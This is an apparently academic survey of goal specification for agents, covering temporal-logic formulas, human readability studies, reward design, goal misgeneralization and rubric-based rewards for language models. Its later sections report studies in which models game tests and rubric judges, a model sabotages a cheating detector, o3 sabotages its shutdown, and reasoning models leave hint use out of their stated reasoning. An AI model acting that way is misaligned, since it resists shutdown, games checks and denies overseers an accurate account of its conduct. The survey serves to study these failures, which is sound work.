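Goal programs often provide rewards for intermediate steps. These rewards could help an agent however its goal is represented, so some of the apparent benefit of symbolic goals may come from denser rewards.

In Guo and colleagues' comparison, all five agents earned 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for touching something forbidden, yet their success on the long Letter formulas ranged from 1% to 94%. Denser rewards therefore can't explain the differences. In Jackermeier and Abate's original experiments, DeepLTL received a positive reward only for completing a whole sequence, though its early training on one-step sequences rewarded it for things that later became intermediate steps. The tests of ARM-FM on several tasks at once separated the effects of rewards and descriptions more directly. Agents did well when given both the machine's rewards and the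 descriptions of its states, but struggled when given only one.

Breaking the task into subgoals is a better alternative explanation. GenZ-LTL generalizes best even though its policy never receives the whole formula, and LTL2Action, whose policy does, generalizes worst. The agents also differ in their networks and in how they handle avoidance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subgoals. But it suggests that policies benefit more from familiar subgoals than from a symbolic description of the entire task.

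The formula still matters because the subgoals come from it. Once someone has written a new formula, software can turn it into an automaton and list its subgoals without training. With an English instruction, a language model or a person would have to work out the subgoals and might get their order wrong.

Neither Jackermeier and Abate nor Guo and colleagues compared their agents with one trained on English versions of the same goals. In the closest test, by Li and colleagues, a robot arm did much better with predicates combined by rule than with a network trained on whole tasks. This shows that built-in rules of composition help, but not whether formulas work better than sentences.

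A more direct test would train the same agent three times with identical subgoals and rewards, describing the subgoals with formulas in one run, English phrases in another and arbitrary code numbers in the third. The agent might handle new sequences of familiar subgoals just as well with code numbers, since it would have practised every subgoal. With code numbers, it would fail if a subgoal were itself a new combination, such as "a blue object that isn't a square", because it couldn't work out what to reach from an unfamiliar number.

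## Whether people can read a goal program and predict what an agent will do

Supporters of symbolic goals often argue that people can read them. Reading a goal can mean explaining what it says, predicting how an agent will pursue it, or noticing a mistake in it, and someone may be able to do one of these but not the others. A reader could explain that the program for the ball game gives a point for each new combination of ball and bin, yet not foresee that an agent in a room with two bins will throw each ball into one bin and then the other. If the designer wanted only one point per ball, the reader has also missed a mistake in the program.

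### Misreading "until" and "always"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) tested how well people understand LTL. A first round with 90 students supplied most of the questions for surveys of three further groups. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
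| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their answers aloud | 24% | 47% |

Many mistakes involved "until". The rule that the player may not throw before the bin is on the bed was $\neg t\, \mathcal{U}\, o$. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11, thought that an "until" formula could be true even if its second condition never became true. On that reading, a player who never moves the bin and never throws has followed the rule, but in LTL she has broken it because the bin has to reach the bed at some point. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another misreading, in which the first condition has to stop being true as soon as the second becomes true. The player would then have to throw a ball at the moment the bin arrived on the bed.

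When participants wrote formulas themselves, they most often left out "always" ($\Box$). Suppose $t$ means that the player throws and $g$ means that the player is on the rug. The formula $t \to g$ applies only to the first step, so a player who doesn't throw immediately can throw from anywhere later. A rule for the whole game has to be $\Box(t \to g)$.

Ambiguous English caused some of the errors. Of roughly 134 wrong formulas from the 57 students, 18 matched a reasonable alternative reading of the sentence, such as taking "blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light has to be off first. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, again found mistakes even among experts.

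A language model could write the formula instead, but someone still has to check it. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case it treated "unless" as a simple negation, when the requirement meant that something should continue until a condition occurred. Newer models probably do better, but a person who can't read the formulas can't tell which ones are wrong. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers helping such readers with a short explanation that links each part of the formula to the original requirement, and with software that draws the formula as a timeline. If the model mistranslated the requirement, though, its explanation may repeat the mistake.

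### Judging everything a goal allows

Approving a robot's goal is harder than translating it, because the reader has to consider every behaviour the goal permits. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express measurements and time limits. For example, $\Box_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$ requires the quantity $z$ to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

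In one study, 62 participants looked at maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with constraints on the blue team's movements. For each map, they had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet the constraints. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the constraints in the pool guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that every plan would win would have averaged 50%.

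Participants were usually right about constraints that guaranteed a win, but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety check, this mistake is more dangerous than rejecting a safe goal, because the reader approves a goal that allows failure.

Participants saw some constraints as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation for their mistakes. The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to be very confident in their answers, right or wrong. Greater familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28).

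Researchers had rarely tested their claims about readability. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable by people. None included a test of whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications it produced.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's judgements of specifications by having them work through examples. In their game, an agent wins if it reaches a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Before answering, two groups had to draw paths that met the specification. They drew three winning paths to approve it or one losing path to reject it. Software checked whether one group's paths met the specification. That group was right 67% of the time, compared with 66% for the group without the software and 62% for people who drew nothing.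 Guessing would have given 50%.

These differences were not significant. With about 15 people per group, the five-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so drawing paths might still help moderately.

People did much better in Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), *Goals vs. Rewards*. Fifteen people, most of whom had never taken an AI course, predicted behaviour in three simple tasks, such as a robot delivering a suitcase. They saw either a list of facts that the robot had to make true or a table of points, then chose the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right in 42 of 45 cases with the facts and 41 of 45 with the points. The tasks involved no chance and only six or seven facts each. Participants probably also benefited from seeing the possible behaviours, which those in the capture-the-flag study had to imagine.

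Another 15 people did the reverse and specified the behaviour shown in a video. Only 18% of their lists of facts were correct, compared with 47% of their tables of points. They often included "the robot is holding the suitcase", which is true partway through the video but false at the end. When Rani and colleagues highlighted facts as they became false, five new participants got 73% of the lists and 67% of the tables right. The 15 people seem to have described how the task unfolds when they were supposed to describe only its final state. An operator for sequences, like `then` in the language for the bedroom games, would suit that way of thinking, but the study didn't include one.

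Formal goals might be most useful for finding behaviours to show people. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting example behaviours together with specifications. On a small grid, software can search for a path that meets the constraints but loses the game, so the reader only has to recognize the failure. But this search works only if someone has defined what counts as losing. Hurley and colleagues note that failure is harder to define for intentions like watching out for nearby cyclists.

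### Four numbers and an agent that never eats

Even when a goal is easy to read, the behaviour with the highest return may not be what the designer expected. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a simple task. An agent on a small grid, with water in one corner and food in another, should spend as little time hungry as possible over 200 steps. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

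Participants chose four numbers as rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards that failed to express the task in at least some layouts. One participant chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Under these rewards, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The rewards still look sensible, since the best situation gets the highest reward and the worst gets the lowest.

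Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If it leaves, it has a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. Even a successful trip earns 2.7 on the way there and about 10 while the agent eats, then loses 9 on the way back. The total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, compared with about 8.4 for staying at the water.

Most participants (83%) chose at least some numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Participants understood what each number meant but often failed to predict the behaviour that the four numbers together would favour.

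Language models also make this kind of error. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions that Eureka generated for 20 dexterous manipulation tasks. With 10.4% of the functions, agents earned high rewards while failing the task.

### Paying for progress

Rewarding progress often makes unexpected behavior optimal. Suppose a robot gets one point for each toy it puts in a box and loses nothing for taking one out. There are three toys on the floor, each move takes one step, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot puts all three toys away and stops, its return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. If it then keeps taking one toy out and putting it back forever, its return rises to 6.16.

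Ng and colleagues' potential-based shaping prevents this. Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be minus the number of toys on the floor, so that the reward for each step is $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In a tidy room, taking out a toy now earns $0.9 \times (-1) - 0 = -0.9$, and putting it back earns 1. The second reward comes a step later, so it is discounted to 0.9, and the rewards for the cycle add up to zero.

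However, these rewards give the robot no reason to tidy. Tidying all three toys and stopping has a return of $1.2 + 0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 3$. If the robot never touches the toys, it earns 0.3 at every step, and its return is also 3. Another reward, such as ten points when the last toy goes into the box, therefore has to specify the goal, while the progress reward only guides learning.

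Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that depends only on the latest step and doesn't have this form will change the best policy for some combination of environment and original reward. It may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check that environment.

Readers can easily overlook a loop that gives the agent a net reward on each pass, even in a short program such as ARM-FM's reward machine for Meta-World. Writing the goal as an automaton has a practical advantage here, because software could find such a loop by adding up the rewards along every cycle.

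### What the trained network pursues

Even a correct reward function doesn't determine what a trained agent will do. Booth and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with the same reward and measured performance on the true task. Over ten runs of 5,000 games each, the average total score was 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with the other. When they repeated the test with 30 runs, the gap was smaller but still large.

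The reward affects how the network's weights change during training. Afterwards, the network chooses actions from what it observes and doesn't have to contain anything like the reward function. If the bin is on the bed in every training game, an agent that aims for the bin and one that aims for the middle of the bed may earn the same reward. If they do, training doesn't favor aiming for the bin, even if the program explicitly names it.

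Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end.

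In a similar test described by Abel and Ho, psychologists move the water in a maze after a rat has learned where to find it. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit. The CoinRun agents don't fit either description well, because they ignored the coin's new position but got past obstacles in levels they had never seen, which takes more than a fixed habit.

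In another 2022 paper, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was receiving negative rewards.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a language model on programming tasks where it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. In 12% of runs of one test, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The effects of a reward may therefore depend on text outside the reward function,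 and nobody could have predicted them by reading the reward code alone.

### Goals stored as sentences

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents largely avoid these problems. A language agent combines a language model with a program that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. The program prompts the model with the relevant sentences to choose the agent's next action. Their main example is a simulated town with 25 inhabitants that researchers at Stanford and Google built in 2023. The researchers gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and she began inviting others.

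The argument has three parts. Designers can state a goal in English instead of writing a reward function, and the model's general knowledge helps it interpret the goal sensibly. A model told to tidy up the toys is unlikely to keep taking one out and putting it back. The agent also gets its goal from the stored text, without training on that particular task, so it has less chance to confuse the goal with something that happened to accompany it, like the end of the level in CoinRun. Finally, people can read the agent's goals and plans and change them by editing a sentence.

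An agent uses stored sentences while it acts, whereas a readable reward function usually affects it only through training. This makes the sentences a better basis for predicting what the agent will do, provided that they govern its behavior. But the model that interprets them is a trained network, and its training may have given it tendencies that are not in the text.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that a written goal strongly influences what an agent does but doesn't fully determine it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a written goal and then exposed them to competing goals during long tasks. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but every model drifted to some extent.

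Palisade Research, an organization that studies risky AI behaviour, had OpenAI's o3 model solve a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. After the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the model still sabotaged it in seven of 100 runs. Anyone who relied on that instruction to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong in those seven runs. The model also had instructions to finish the problems, so some of these failures may reflect a conflict between two written goals rather than a hidden goal.

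An agent's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Newer models may be more open, but the plans an overseer reads could also leave out something important.

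Even if the text completely governed the agent's behaviour, people would still have to judge what it allows. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study approved many constraints that permitted a loss, and they did no better when the constraints were in English. A language model may interpret an instruction more sensibly than a planner that follows it literally, which reduces the need to foresee every loophole. But the overseer then has to predict how the model will interpret the instruction as well as understand it.

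Overseers can test how much an agent depends on its stored goal by editing the goal and watching what changes. If they replaced the Valentine's Day party in the character's goal with a book club and removed the party from her memories and plans, she should stop inviting people to it. If she didn't, something other than the stored text would be driving her behaviour. The test covers only the situations overseers try, and a sentence that controls the agent in a quiet town may have less influence when it faces a conflict or a long task.

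## Tests and rubrics as rewards for language models

Structured goals are already common in the training of language models. Developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests or answers that meet a list of criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes using rule-based programs to check the model's logic, code and instruction following, and a second language model with a rubric to judge its research reports. These checkers can use only the model's text or the result of running it, whereas the reward code that language models write for simulated robots can read exact positions from the simulator.

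### Training with verifiable rewards

Researchers call the method with tests and answer keys reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, it now underlies most open reasoning models. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each answer. In maths, it extracts the final result and compares it with an answer key. In programming, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which are short programs that each check one expected result.
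3. An answer that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.
4. A learning algorithm makes the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less probable.

A popular algorithm for the last step, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

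where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

If one of four answers passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A test suite is a goal program in the sense used so far. Suppose the model has to write a function that takes a list of the balls that landed in the bin and returns one point for each different ball. The suite might be:

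```
assert score(["red"]) == 1
assert score(["red", "blue"]) == 2
assert score(["red", "red", "blue"]) == 2
```

Each line is a separate condition that a person can read, and the suite joins them with "and", so the code has to pass all three. Like the `at-end` preferences in the bedroom games, the suite checks only the final result. Memory isn't a problem here, since the model's state normally includes all the text it has written so far.

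A test suite can accept wrong solutions (false positives) or reject correct ones (false negatives). Without the third line, this suite would accept a function that only counts landings. If a fourth line called a helper function, `unique_balls`, that the task description never mentioned, the suite would reject most correct solutions.

### Expert tests that misstate the task

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. The projects' developers wrote the tests to accompany the original fix. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three experienced engineers, then removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

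OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow, because they required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original repair introduced but the description never mentions, so a correct repair without that function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things the description left out. In one case, the tests cover three faults but the description covers only one.

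The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. Since OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, flaws are probably less common among the rest. The flaws also favour models trained on the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled the parameter's name from its knowledge of the software's release history.

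OpenAI therefore recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents, supervised by a researcher, confirmed 200 of these, and a separate group of engineers confirmed 249. Some tests were again too strict, but others were too weak and let incomplete repairs pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, weak tests were the problem the engineers chose most often.

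The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are weak or because the models guess or remember details missing from the description.

OpenAI says developers write such tests to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to define every acceptable solution. Even when each line of a test suite is clear, the suite as a whole can amount to the goal of repairing the code the way the developers did.

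Training sets have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding models. In 1,091 of them (48%), the tests rejected a valid alternative repair. The language models that carried out the audit had to produce a repair that the tests rejected, but they also decided whether that repair was reasonable.

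Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for the opposite error in 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified. A language model tried to write repairs that passed the tests without solving the problem. With an older model, the tests for 22.4% of the problems accepted a repair that behaved differently from the original repair on some input. With a newer model, the share averaged 57.8%. Such a difference is not always a mistake, and counting only inputs that the description mentions lowers the shares to 8.2% and 21.8%. Stricter tests are also hard to write, since 61.9% of the replacement tests that a language model wrote failed on the correct repair.

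### From criteria to one number

Unit tests cannot check whether medical advice is sound. A rubric replaces each test with a written criterion, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same with science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The judge returns a verdict $c_j$ of 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average

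$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Training with verifiable rewards is the special case of one criterion, which a program checks.

Suppose a parent writes that her two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C. Answer A only tells her to go to a hospital now. Answer B lists warning signs, gives feeding advice and suggests waiting until the morning. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

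| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help right away | essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests offering feeds more often | optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

Both answers earn 1.9 of 2.9 possible points. If they were in the same group, GRPO would give them the same advantage and so treat them as equally good, even though B leaves out the most important advice. Doubling the first weight would put A ahead, but adding a few minor criteria could erase that lead.

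A developer could reward only answers that meet every criterion, but then A and B would both earn zero. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all of them only 36% of the time. On the benchmark in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the best model met every criterion in 40.4% of tasks, and several scored below 5%. Partial credit lets a model learn from incomplete answers that are better than its other answers.

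Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with the labels, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids fixed weights by leaving the weighting to the judge, but nobody can recompute the reward from separate verdicts on each criterion.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) finds the criteria differently. Language models first write several responses of varying quality to an instruction. Another model then lists the ways they could fail and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. The judge scores a response on each item 25 times, and the method averages the scores. For items such as "Does the text contain three commas?", the judge also writes a short program, and the method averages the program's result with the judge's score. The method then trains the model to prefer whichever of two responses has the higher weighted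 total.

### Rubrics against ratings and reward models

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, the version with a single rating based on the whole rubric did best. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it was up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was up to 7%.

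A smaller experiment, with HealthBench questions for both training and testing, helps separate two possible causes of the gain:

| Training reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating based on a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric alone raised the score by about eight points, about as much as showing the judge a reference answer, and the two together raised it by 12. Rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%, close to the 35.9% for rubrics written by a language model with reference answers. The labels in the rubrics had no measurable benefit in another test, where training without them gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the complete rubrics.

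GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so its mistakes could have inflated the training reward and the final score in the same way. The improvement was smaller on the multiple-choice test, which mostly avoids this problem.

The checklist study compared its method with two learned reward models, neural networks that give each response a single score. The starting model scored 78.1 on InFoBench, which checks whether a response meets each part of an instruction. Training with the reward models raised this to 82.0 and 83.5, and training with checklists raised it to 84.1. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the model below its starting score, to 76.1. On a strict test of exact instructions, training with the reward models lowered the score from 72.5 to 68.0 and 70.2, while training with checklists left it almost unchanged at 72.6.

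Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks. But one of the reward models did much better on AlpacaEval, which measures general conversation. Checklists had the clearest advantage on benchmarks that consist of separate requirements.

Later papers suggest that rubrics work best in combination with other rewards. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a judge with rubrics agreed with human preferences more often than the strongest open reward model, by an average of 5.1 points across four benchmarks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) examines a model that another group had trained with rubrics, which had become better at open-ended writing but worse at following exact instructions. The paper's own method combines rubrics with an overall score and programs that check exact constraints, and it scored higher on average.

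### Random errors and errors that pay

Checkers and judges tend to make different mistakes. In one comparison on maths problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If such errors were random, they would weaken the learning signal by the factor

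$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that fail. The factor is 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model, so learning would be slower with the language model but would still go in the right direction. In an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model collapsed when only 30% were wrong.

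Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones, because the model can learn the pattern. In one controlled experiment, every answer that contained a certain word earned a reward, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Errors in real test suites persist, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how these errors affect training by training two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about 105 per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two copies differed by only 0.20 points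 after 400 training steps, averaged over five runs.

About half of the rewarded false positives had genuine bugs. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weak tests. This is reassuring for small models and short tasks. More capable models may behave differently, since Rajan's newer model found wrong repairs that passed the tests in far more problems than the older one did.

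### Higher scores, worse answers

A model trained with rubrics can exploit the judge's mistakes or what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three more capable language models check the judge's verdicts.

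With GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the judge credited for the first time at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same types of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read unstated claims into an answer, or accepted loosely related content. In the example of the baby with a fever, a judge might give the first point to an answer that mentions hospitals but never tells the parent to go to one.

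A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. The panel models compared answers from before and after medical training that used the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

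Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. All the evaluators were also language models, though they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

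*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. In the paper, after a small model trained on medical rubrics, its score for meeting case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate, physician-written criteria for appropriate advice fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long, and in one, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

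Before any training, the researchers found the incentive for this by editing answers and recalculating the reward. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. Such tests are easy to run on a rubric because each criterion has its own verdict.

Their remedy sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. This recovered about a third of the loss without any change to the criteria's wording. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The full method raised the score for appropriate advice to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Part of that gap comes from the untrained model's cautious answers, which missed most of the case-specific criteria.

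The grouping can change which answer scores higher. In the fever example, a developer could put medical help and aspirin in one group, and warning signs and feeding in the other. Answer A would then score 0.66 and B 0.34. But if medical help and warning signs formed one group, and feeding and aspirin the other, A would score 0 and B 0.41. The second grouping gives the more dangerous answer the higher score, even though it looks reasonable because it separates the decision about medical care from advice on care at home.

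Rubric training doesn't always fail this way. In the same study, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares rubric judges in three professional domains and concludes that training works even with imperfect ones. But it measures success with stronger language models that also apply a rubric, so it can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't mention.

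Some developers try to prevent exploitation by changing the rubric. The checklist researchers noticed early on that their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. They added a criterion with the highest possible weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and without irrelevant material. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training.

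### What changes when a judge replaces code

Written criteria allow training on tasks that no program can score. They can also avoid the problem of overly narrow tests. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), the criteria for a web application describe only what a user would notice, such as a panel that opens after a click. Any code that produces this behaviour can meet the criterion, whatever its functions are called.

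The text of a rubric no longer determines the goal by itself, because the reward also depends on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues gave several judges the same medical rubrics and the same answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%, mostly because it gave credit too easily. In Abel and Ho's terms, these rewards share a syntax but can differ in semantics, because they may rank the same policies differently. A developer who replaces the judge with a newer model may therefore change the goal without editing the rubric. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), most research on rubrics treats the choice of judge as an implementation detail. It would be more accurate to treat the judge and its instructions as part of the goal program.

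The audits of SWE-bench show that code can misstate a goal just as badly. But when engineers dispute a test, they can usually run it again, get the same result, and find the line responsible. With a judge, they can find the criterion responsible, but they can't tell from its wording how the judge will apply it to the next answer.

Developers can limit the judge's role by giving it only the criteria that need interpretation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly trains a judge by checking the values the judge extracts for verifiable criteria and the credit it gives for vaguer ones. It isn't always obvious which criteria code can safely check. A program that checked the rule about aspirin by searching for the word would penalize an answer that warned the parent not to give the baby any. A language model would probably understand the warning, but it might overlook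 a recommendation in the middle of a long answer.

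## Abstract and conflicting human goals

A developer who writes a test suite or a rubric already has a fairly clear idea of success. Many human goals are vaguer, such as doing well in school, an example from Davidson and colleagues. People also have conflicting goals, and translating each one well still doesn't produce a single score for all of them.

### One sentence, several programs

Davidson and colleagues suggest representing vague goals, such as "do well in school", with a probability distribution over programs. The idea comes from rational meaning construction, an approach that Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) present in *From Word Models to World Models*. In this approach, a meaning function maps a sentence, in its context, to a distribution over expressions in a probabilistic programming language, whose programs can make random choices. An inference function then runs these expressions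 to compute what is probably true.

Their main example is a tug-of-war tournament. A program gives each player a strength drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a tendency to be lazy. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, translates remarks about the matches into conditions on these variables. The system then simulates 1,000 situations that fit the conditions and uses them to compute its answers. For instance, it gives a newcomer a 23.9% chance of beating Josh, who has won every match so far.

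Codex can turn vague words into numeric thresholds. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, which about 31% of players would reach. A threshold of 70 would have admitted only 16%. Wong and colleagues concede that such a choice is arbitrary, though they find Codex's values reasonable. Codex also produced thresholds for "love" and "hate" from a few examples, such as one in which liking a restaurant meant a utility above zero.

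The tournament mostly involves uncertainty within a program, such as how strong Josh is. With "do well in school", the bigger uncertainty is which program to run. In a footnote, Wong and colleagues imagine a background model that is uncertain about the code itself. They think making this practical would require new methods, so they have the language model propose code directly.

### Three ways to do well in school

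Suppose Maya tells a planning assistant that she wants to do well in school. The assistant considers three programs, each of which returns a score from 0 to 100:

- Grades (probability 50%): her average mark at the end of the year
- Learning (30%): the percentage of this year's topics that she can still explain a year later
- Passing (20%): 100 if she passes every subject, and 0 otherwise

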